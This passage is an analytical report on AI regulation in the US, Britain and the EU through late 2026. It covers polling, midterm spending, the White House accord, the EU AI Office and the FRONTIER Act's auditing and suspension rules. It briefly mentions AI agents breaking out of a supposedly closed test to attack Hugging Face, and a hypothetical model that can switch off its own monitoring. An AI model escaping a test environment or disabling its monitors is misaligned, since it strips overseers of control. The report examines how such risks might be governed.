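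The public was also defending the status quo. States could already regulate AI, so opponents of the moratorium only had to stop one clause, and the obstacles that usually block popular proposals helped them. Their victory was incomplete, because in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a lighter law focused on transparency and incident reports. National opinion had barely moved between the two dates, so a shift in public demand cannot explain his change of mind.

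SB 53 dropped the liability provisions that companies had fought hardest in the earlier bill, and followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto. Anthropic endorsed it, which split the industry. Public support probably explains why the subject came back, since a senator whose bill had failed would have had little reason to try again on an unpopular issue. But the companies' objections had more influence on how strict the law was. Similarly, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act only after negotiating it closer to California's version.

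Britain also has a gap between polls and law, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to American institutions. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, and the party then won a large majority. Such a government faces no filibuster or presidential veto, and the House of Lords can only delay its bills. Ministers still postponed the legislation several times and then shelved plans for a general AI bill, while 89% of people surveyed by the Ada Lovelace Institute said independent regulation was important.

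Vetoes can't explain this, so the more likely reasons are that voters gave the issue little weight and the government had other priorities. Ministers wanted AI investment, and press reports attributed the early delays to a wish to stay in step with the Trump administration. Few voters were likely to punish ministers for the delays. Most respondents in the Institute's poll had already feared that the interests of large technology companies would come before the public's.

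British ministers moved faster on a narrower harm, where it was clear who the victims were and what the law should forbid. In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced sexualised images of real women, and soon afterwards the government brought into force an offence of creating such images.

### Trump and the Senate in autumn 2026

Trump's language on AI changed much more than his policy did during the autumn. On 14 September he dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026), to be led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). By 19 November he was telling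 foreign leaders that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

Trump's friendlier remarks came in the weeks around the midterm elections and his firmest rejection came after them, as one would expect from a politician trying to avoid blame. The summer's security breaches might also have persuaded him that some risks were real. Either way, public opinion may have changed what he felt able to say, but it did not produce support for a regulator with legal powers.

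Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within days. On 29 September, one senator blocked a bill that would have made government review of powerful models mandatory. Voters in AIPI's June poll had preferred mandatory review to voluntary review by about three to one.

One senator can block a bill's quick passage when its sponsors ask for unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and roll-call vote. The bill can still pass the ordinary way, but that takes floor time and usually 60 votes. An objection also leaves no record of where the other 99 senators stand. The moratorium vote made senators take a public position, and all but one took the popular side. No senator had to explain a vote against mandatory review.

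### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

Voters' answers about the importance of AI depend heavily on whether they have to choose between issues. These are the main American results from 2026:

| Question | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The single most important issue facing the country (NBC News) | October | 3% named AI data centres |
| Top two issues (The Argument) | May–June | 6% named AI |
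| Whether AI is very important to your vote (Pew Research Center) | September–October | 44%, placing it 11th of 16 issues |
| Whether data centres were a factor in your vote (exit polls) | November | More than half said crucial or major |

The NBC result comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and the Pew result comes from Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). Pew asked about each issue separately, so a person could call all 16 very important, and 44% ranked only eleventh. The 3% and 6% better indicate how many people might change their vote because of AI.

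AI ranks higher in some other polls, though no major poll put it first. UA.News' *Emerson ranked war with Iran first among voting factors* reports that AI regulation came just after immigration and petrol prices in a September survey by Emerson College Polling. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey. The surveys used different lists of issues, which can easily move a subject several places.

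Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, argues that 3% is a lot for a subject that nobody would have named in 2024. AI's salience did grow during the year, but a rise from nothing to 3% would decide only the closest races, and only if those voters were willing to abandon their usual party.

### Who spent money on the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections, fought over AI in 2026. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025, a month after the moratorium failed. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that one group in this fight had $25 million in backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. Leading the Future wants a single, light set of federal rules. *What AI companies want for their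 midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) describes its aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them.

Public First, the rival network, supports stricter rules, but AI money paid for much of its campaign too. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the network's donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million, and that Anthropic has given millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections.

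The most widely repeated totals come from a Politico investigation. Ynet (2026), an Israeli news site, gives them as $44.4 million from groups that favour regulation and $27.9 million from industry supporters. Other counts differ.

| Count | For stricter rules | For lighter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, reported by Ynet | $44.4m | $27.9m |
| CNBC, from federal filings up to 20 October | about $39m | about $34m |
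| Newsweek, from third-quarter federal filings | not totalled | more than $29m |
| Network totals after the election | more than $63m | at least $54m |

The CNBC figures, from UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, combine primaries and general-election races. Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (2026) reports Newsweek's count, which leaves out non-profits that don't disclose their donors. The last row comes from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own figure.

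Politico's $27.9 million looks too low as a total for the industry's side. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries alone, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. The network then spent about $8 million more on general-election races, by CNBC's count. Counts of congressional races also leave out its spending on state contests, such as more than $2 million on the Republican candidate for governor of Florida.

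The groups favouring regulation spent more in every count that totals both sides. Their lead was about 59% on Politico's figures but 15% to 17% on the other two, and the smaller lead is more believable because it appears in two separate counts. Neither network was among the biggest spenders. NDTV Profit reports that Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election and the crypto industry's main super PAC spent $166 million.

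### Alex Bores's defeat

The networks fought hardest over one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-sponsored the state's AI safety act. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent about $8 million against Bores, and WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes an early advertisement warning that laws like New York's would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Groups supporting Bores spent $15 million by most counts, and $19 million by Politico's. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, 39% to 35%.

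Leading the Future could claim that it had beaten Bores, who wrote a state AI law, and it wanted other lawmakers to take that as a warning. But Bores's allies had outspent it by about two to one, and WUWM reported just before the vote that the spending seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. A four-point loss in one wealthy district is weak evidence about whether voters there opposed AI regulation, because they were choosing a successor to a long-serving congressman and AI was one of many differences between the candidates.

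The winners lost support after the victory. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit, and the network's only named Democratic donor distanced himself from it in October. Both networks also became cautious. Sledge found that AI groups had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the Bores race, but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

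Advertisements from these groups often did not mention AI. The Los Angeles Times describes one that quoted Trump's praise for a Republican from Utah and another that praised a Democrat from Oregon for standing up to drug companies. A Republican in Montana lost a primary by 30 points after $877,000 of such advertising for his opponent. Voters could not have judged anyone's AI policy from those messages, so this spending buys goodwill with the winner without testing public opinion.

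The network can't rely on the goodwill of the candidates it backs either. The Florida candidate, Byron Donalds, won and supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

### What the election result shows

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November (Corbett, 2026, *Post-Midterms Report Stresses Economic Populism Propelled Democrats to Victory*). Brad Carson, co-founder of Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The strongest evidence for his view is from heavily Republican South Carolina, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite more than $4 million from the AI super PAC Leading the Future. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost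 in South Carolina*).

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, of whom 41 won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. Stan's statement is consistent with these results only if it covers a smaller group of races, probably the contested ones. The win rates of 85% and 59% are weak evidence of influence anyway, because a network that funds candidates in safe seats will nearly always back winners.

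Graham's defeat also has other explanations. Trump's approval had fallen to 30%, and 44% of registered voters told Pew Research Center that they saw their vote as a vote against him (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). Pew surveyed 5,062 adults, including 3,917 registered voters, from 28 September to 4 October. In CBS News exit polls, most voters thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was wrong. In surveys Corbett cites, 41% of swing voters gave the most weight to the economy, jobs and the cost of living when choosing a candidate.

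AI may have mattered in South Carolina because of the industry's campaign spending. An advertisement against Graham told viewers that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". Spending by an unpopular industry can turn a subject that gets little attention into a campaign issue, which might explain why the networks avoided close races. But nobody can separate that effect from a national swing against Republicans.

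In the exit polls, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, and more than half called data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters also opposed a new data centre in their area but mostly voted Republican anyway. Voters can sincerely call an issue a major factor without letting it change their vote. Reason also notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, although this could mean that candidates on both sides had taken the same position.

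### Data centres, jobs and fear of losing control

Voters' anger about data centres differs from fear of losing control of AI. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area, 48% strongly. According to Reason, the main cause is electricity prices. Making AI systems perfectly obedient would not address that complaint, because they would use just as much power.

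Worry about jobs has also grown. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers fear technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. This too would be a reason to want regulation, even for people who aren't thinking about machines escaping human control.

According to Ynet's account of the Politico investigation, AI safety campaigners succeeded by turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday worries about lost jobs, children's safety online and, above all, data centres. Democrats ran 659 advertisements mentioning data centres in this election cycle, after running none between 2020 and 2024. Another 387 advertisements attacked the big technology companies. Extinction still came up occasionally, as when the Georgia senator Jon Ossoff talked in his victory speech about tech leaders who build bunkers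 while warning about the systems they are creating.

Voters' anger over data centres probably overlaps with their anger over control of AI. In AIPI's June experiment, opposition to a local data centre fell by 19 points once voters could choose one with AI guardrails, which suggests that up to a fifth of them opposed the centre partly because of the AI inside it. The exit poll results that CBS News, Reason and NDTV Profit report cannot show how large the overlap is, because they cover data centres and AI's general effect on society but not control of AI.

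A new member of Congress who campaigned against data centres and won could interpret that mandate as a call for lower electricity bills or a zoning rule, and do nothing to regulate frontier models. Voters who wanted independent safety testing might not get it.

### What had become law by December 2026

Public opinion changed policy fastest on data centres. In November, voters in 41 places decided on local measures, most of them bans, moratoriums or zoning limits, and opponents of data centres won in all but two, according to Reason. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. Residents could make these rules themselves, without persuading a legislature or a president, and they knew which building they were voting about. Lax and Phillips would expect policy to follow the majority under conditions close to these.

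Only a few states have advanced rules on frontier models. California and New York have laws on transparency and incident reporting. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote state AI laws, won seats in the House of Representatives with Public First's help. Congress has not displaced the states' laws, but it has not required independent checks on frontier models either, and the mandatory-review bill has not become law. Britain still has no general AI law.

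The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI, and public pressure of the kind seen in America had little to do with it. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared and before Pew recorded the jump in public worry. Ynet notes that Europe's rules were introduced from the top down, without campaigns costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

The midterm results could not have changed federal law by December, because the new Congress does not sit until January 2027. Democratic majorities will be able to hold hearings and choose which bills reach a vote. They could bring back mandatory review and put every senator on record, as the moratorium vote did. Passing it would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Leading the Future has said it will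 keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

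## What independent oversight exists, and what has been proposed?

The European Union is the only Western jurisdiction where a public body can demand access to a frontier model for testing and then keep the model off the market. American and British officials test such models only when the companies agree. Bills, drafts and open letters propose changes to this, and they differ mainly in who appoints the evaluators, who pays, what the evaluators may see, whether anyone can stop a model, and what happens to a company that refuses. Pollsters have asked the public about almost none of these points.

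### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the "constitution" under which the companies agreed to police themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The accord therefore covers today's frontier models, whether or not they outperform people at nearly everything.

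The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four "layers". Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they don't hack into systems "in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

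Suppose a company's software stops recording what its agents do overnight. The internal team should notice. If it doesn't, the outside auditor should notice and would then tell the directors. If the directors decide that the repair can wait, the process ends there, because the four layers don't include telling the government or the public.

The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard, although the companies promise to meet regularly and develop standards. One company could hire a firm to read its policies for a week, another could open its systems to experts for months, and both would have met its terms. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as "morally binding" but creating no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,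 sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is fair, since a company remains in charge if nobody can force it to hire or obey an outside evaluator. The signers conceded that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later.

### Government testers in the United States and Britain

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American government's main office for testing frontier models. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which set it up under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Companies agree to give it access to their models, sometimes before release, and its staff look for abilities that threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks. CAISI can tell a company what it found but cannot delay a launch.

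An executive order of 2 June 2026 extended this cooperative approach, instructing the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" (quoted in EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). Officials then wrote a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the large companies had met officials at the White House to clear up confusion, while smaller ones were unhappy about the secrecy. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined others in asking Trump to release the framework. While it stays private, outsiders can't judge how strict the tests are or find out whether a company declined to take part.

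OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's leading institution on frontier AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, the company's 2 June plan would copy the requirements of several state laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own. Companies would deal with one tester and one set of rules, but states could do little if the federal rules proved weak.

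Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, and its staff had found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined. Developers often fix such weaknesses before a launch, so the institute has some influence without legal powers. But it sees only what companies choose to show it, and they can stop cooperating without breaking the law. Ministers have shelved the legislation Labour promised, which would have been the obvious way to change this.

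### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026 and does so through its AI Office. The strictest rules apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

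The AI Office would usually begin by asking a provider for documents. If the documents don't show whether the provider is complying, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access to it through the provider's ordinary interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It may then require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

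The EU's AI Office is much closer to what people seem to mean by an independent regulator than anything in America or Britain, although it is independent of the companies but not of the European Commission. The AI Act also has gaps. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in a test that was supposed to be closed off, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers them. A regulator could reply that an attack on a real company counts as real-world conditions.

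### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All developers of such models must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

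New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report incidents, sets fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill shortly before June.

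Neither California nor New York requires an outside check before a model is released or lets officials stop a model because it is dangerous. California requires companies to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but a company that used none can simply say so. Unlike the White House accord, both states' laws penalize companies for breaking promises they have published.

### One model's path through the FRONTIER Act

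The most detailed American proposal comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that they published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, in June and then split it into separate bills. The draft had a subtitle on CAISI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office. The bill that carries its safety rules, introduced on 23 July, instead gives the main powers to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

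The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A hypothetical company that earned $20 billion and spent $30 billion on AI over the past three years would face those duties if it trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If it used slightly less than 10²⁶ operations, the Act would not cover the model, however capable it was. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which is a serious flaw because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

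Under the bill, the company must register with the Commerce Department, disclose its main owners and pay a fee. The department has no power to turn down a properly completed registration, so this is not licensing. The company must also publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to use or release. It chooses its own danger thresholds, within minimum requirements that the Under Secretary writes.

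Once a year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has followed this framework. A separate body, an independent verification organisation (IVO), judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The company hires both, but an IVO needs a licence from the Under Secretary. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The company may require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The IVO gets unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, it reports to the department and the company simultaneously.

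The IVO's standard is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it estimated the benefits at $100 billion and saw a 2% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $20 billion (0.02 × $1 trillion) and the model would pass, although few people would board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

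When the model is ready, the company publishes a report on the model's intended uses and risk assessments and releases the model. No official or IVO has to approve the launch.

Three months later, the IVO finds that the model can switch off the monitoring software the framework depends on. The IVO has seven days to report this, the company has seven days after that to say what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of the company's response. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for a company that fails to reply. It doesn't expressly require the company to make the recommended repair, although the department's regulations might. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants earlier powers to compel fixes.

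If the IVO concludes that the danger is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, without advance notice if the danger is too urgent to wait. This provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both sides use all of that time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it but needs a new finding based on current facts each time. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate defiance could mean up to 10 years in prison.

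The suspension clause would also restrict the government, because no federal official, including the president, could use any other legal authority to limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

The reporting rules would have been tested by the July breach.

The bill would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a model, but it doesn't define loss of control. OpenAI would have had to report the breach under a loose definition, but under a strict one only if it had to on other grounds.

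The bill would also be slow to work. If Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the department then licensed the first IVO in October 2027, very large developers would have until October 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until April 2029. Only the emergency power would be available from the start.

### What Trahan changed in November

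The July bill would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it.

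Critics disliked this clause most. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to it and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes the same two complaints, though it otherwise praises the bill. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, attacked a three-year bar on state rules, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The bar in the June draft had a three-year limit, while the one in the July bill is narrower but has no end date.

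On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that replaces the bar on state laws with a federal minimum. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. If the revised bill keeps the federal 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, that deadline would replace California's 15 days, but a state could require reports within 24 hours. A state could also require official approval before release, which the July version would forbid.

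Courts would still have to decide whether a state law is more protective when it is stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Companies would also lose much of what they wanted from the bill. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argues for one national approach because companies struggle with conflicting state requirements, and a minimum standard would let states keep adding them.

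Trahan said in her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, that she would release the full text later, but she had not done so by 29 November. The July version went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027.

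### Other plans in Congress and Parliament

Several other American plans are less complete. The SAFE AI Act is an outline, and Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has offered a framework. A Senate draft relies on a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Because this duty doesn't list forbidden acts, it can cover dangers that lawmakers didn't think of. But courts usually decide what was reasonable after somebody has been hurt, which would be too late if the harm were a permanent loss of control.

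Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim want an AI safety board, and Senator Bernie Sanders wants a cabinet-level office. The two could be very different. America's best-known safety board, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes and recommends changes, but another agency decides whether to impose them. A cabinet-level office could have more authority and would be closer to the president.

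The bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. A pause reverses the usual burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a company may proceed until someone finds an imminent danger. In Britain, Alex Sobel's bill would also ban superintelligence, which it defines by the threat posed to the state.

Enforcing either ban would require identifying the forbidden system before it exists. Officials can count the operations used in training, but they can't measure in advance whether a model will be able to overpower a government. A workable ban would probably have to forbid something measurable, such as very large training runs, which would also prohibit some harmless models.

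None of these plans was law in December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks, and some even for bans on superintelligence, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Sobel is a backbench MP, and backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support.

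### Proposals that cross borders

A national regulator can't stop a company in another country, and governments cite fear of falling behind as one reason not to restrain their own companies. The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for an international effort but proposed no inspector or penalty, so it is a request to start designing a scheme.

Amodei's plan is more specific about its first step, embedded evaluators such as METR. They could watch a model during training and read internal discussions, which an annual auditor might never see. Anthropic has committed to this step, but the later steps (common limits and terms with authoritarian states) are still proposals.

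Aaron Scher and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would track advanced computer chips, keep large groups of them in monitored facilities and ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so the treaty would forbid some models too small for the American bill to cover.

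Inspecting chips is sensible because only a few companies can make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. A treaty inspector would still have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work on the same machines, and would need access that rival governments may see as a threat to their secrets. No government has adopted the draft treaty. The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which publishes assessments but has no power over companies.

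### The schemes compared

| Scheme and status in December 2026 | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | Access | Can it stop a model? | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (signed, voluntary) | The company | Not specified, presumably the company | Not specified | No | No penalty |
| CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (operating, voluntary) | The government | Taxpayers | Whatever the company agrees to | No | No penalty |
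| EU AI Office (powers in force) | The European Commission | Mainly the EU budget | Documents, the model and, if needed, source code | Yes, in the EU market | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15m |
| California and New York laws (New York's from January 2027) | No outside checker required | Not applicable | Published frameworks and incident reports | No | Fines of up to $1m per violation, or $3m for repeat violations in New York |
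| FRONTIER Act, annual audit (House bill) | The company | The company | Necessary records and staff, under the company's security rules | No | Up to $1m a day |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO (House bill) | The company, from licensed bodies | The company | Unredacted records, staff and systems | No, but the Secretary of Commerce can | Up to $1m a day, or $10m a day for defying a suspension |
| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic has committed) | The company | Donors, in METR's case | Similar to an employee's | No | No penalty |

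The EU's maximum penalty rises with a company's revenue. For the imaginary developer above, which earns about $6.7 billion a year, it would be about $200 million, the same as 200 days of the American fine of $1 million a day. A company with ten times the revenue would face a maximum of about $2 billion in Europe but the same daily fine in America.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Outside audits have unusually wide support. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena's audience that both the large AI developers and safety advocates favour them. Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, praised the FRONTIER Act's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

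The disagreement is about the company being the auditor's customer. An auditor who wants to keep a contract has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks.

The best evidence that auditors' independence matters comes from pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant normally chose and paid its own environmental auditor. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then cut their pollution.

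The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show whether the payment, the random assignment or the repeated measurements had the largest effect. AI auditors also have a harder task, since no instrument measures whether a model's safeguards are adequate. That probably makes the problem worse, because a lenient judgement is harder to expose than a false reading.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that the FRONTIER Act lacks "truly independent verification" and records made at the time of each decision, and that oversight begins too late without them. An auditor investigating an accident needs to know what the company's staff knew when they approved the model, and can't rely on an explanation they wrote afterwards.

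Accounting also offers a partial answer. After Enron collapsed, Congress required a committee of independent directors to hire each listed company's auditor, banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Companies still pay for their audits. The White House accord borrows the committee of directors, but under its text the committee receives the auditor's reports and does not choose the auditor.

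Supporters of the FRONTIER Act base their case mainly on its licensing of verifiers. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to technical standards written into law because verifiers can change their methods as the models change. Fathom adds that the verifiers would compete and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. The bill requires revocation if a model the IVO verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the company did not make.

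The threat of losing its licence will deter an IVO from hiding problems only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose an IVO has two clients, each paying $20 million a year, and finds a serious weakness at one of them. If it reports the weakness, there is a 30% chance that the client will switch to another IVO, so the expected loss is $6 million. If it keeps quiet and somebody finds out, it loses its licence and $40 million. Keeping quiet is therefore more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 15% (6 ÷ 40). The calculation leaves out professional pride and the possibility of a catastrophe, but the commercial pressure is real, particularly as only a handful of companies would be large enough to need an IVO.

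The bill lets the Under Secretary raise that chance by ordering an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. Routine, random use of this power would resemble the repeated measurements in Gujarat. But the bill also weakens the pressure on IVOs to be strict. It doesn't limit how often a company may change its IVO, and it lets victims of a catastrophe sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without that legal protection, perhaps no firm would accept the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt an IVO.

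A more direct solution would be for the government to assign each IVO and pay it from a levy on developers. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a registration fee, so there is precedent for a larger one. But officials would need enough qualified evaluators to assign, and the people who understand frontier models best often work for the companies or hope to. Companies could also object to giving their most valuable secrets to a firm they hadn't chosen. The EU avoids making developers the evaluators' customers by letting the Commission appoint the experts. METR avoids it by not taking payment from the companies it evaluates, although it still needs their permission to evaluate them.

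Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on whether the IVOs are independent of the AI industry and recommend changes if they are not.

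## Can an AI regulator be independent of the government?

Rules about who hires and pays an auditor protect the auditor from AI companies, but they don't protect a federal regulator from the president. For more than a century, Congress protected regulators by limiting the president's power to fire them. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that Congress may not limit that power for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against companies.

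### What made an American agency independent

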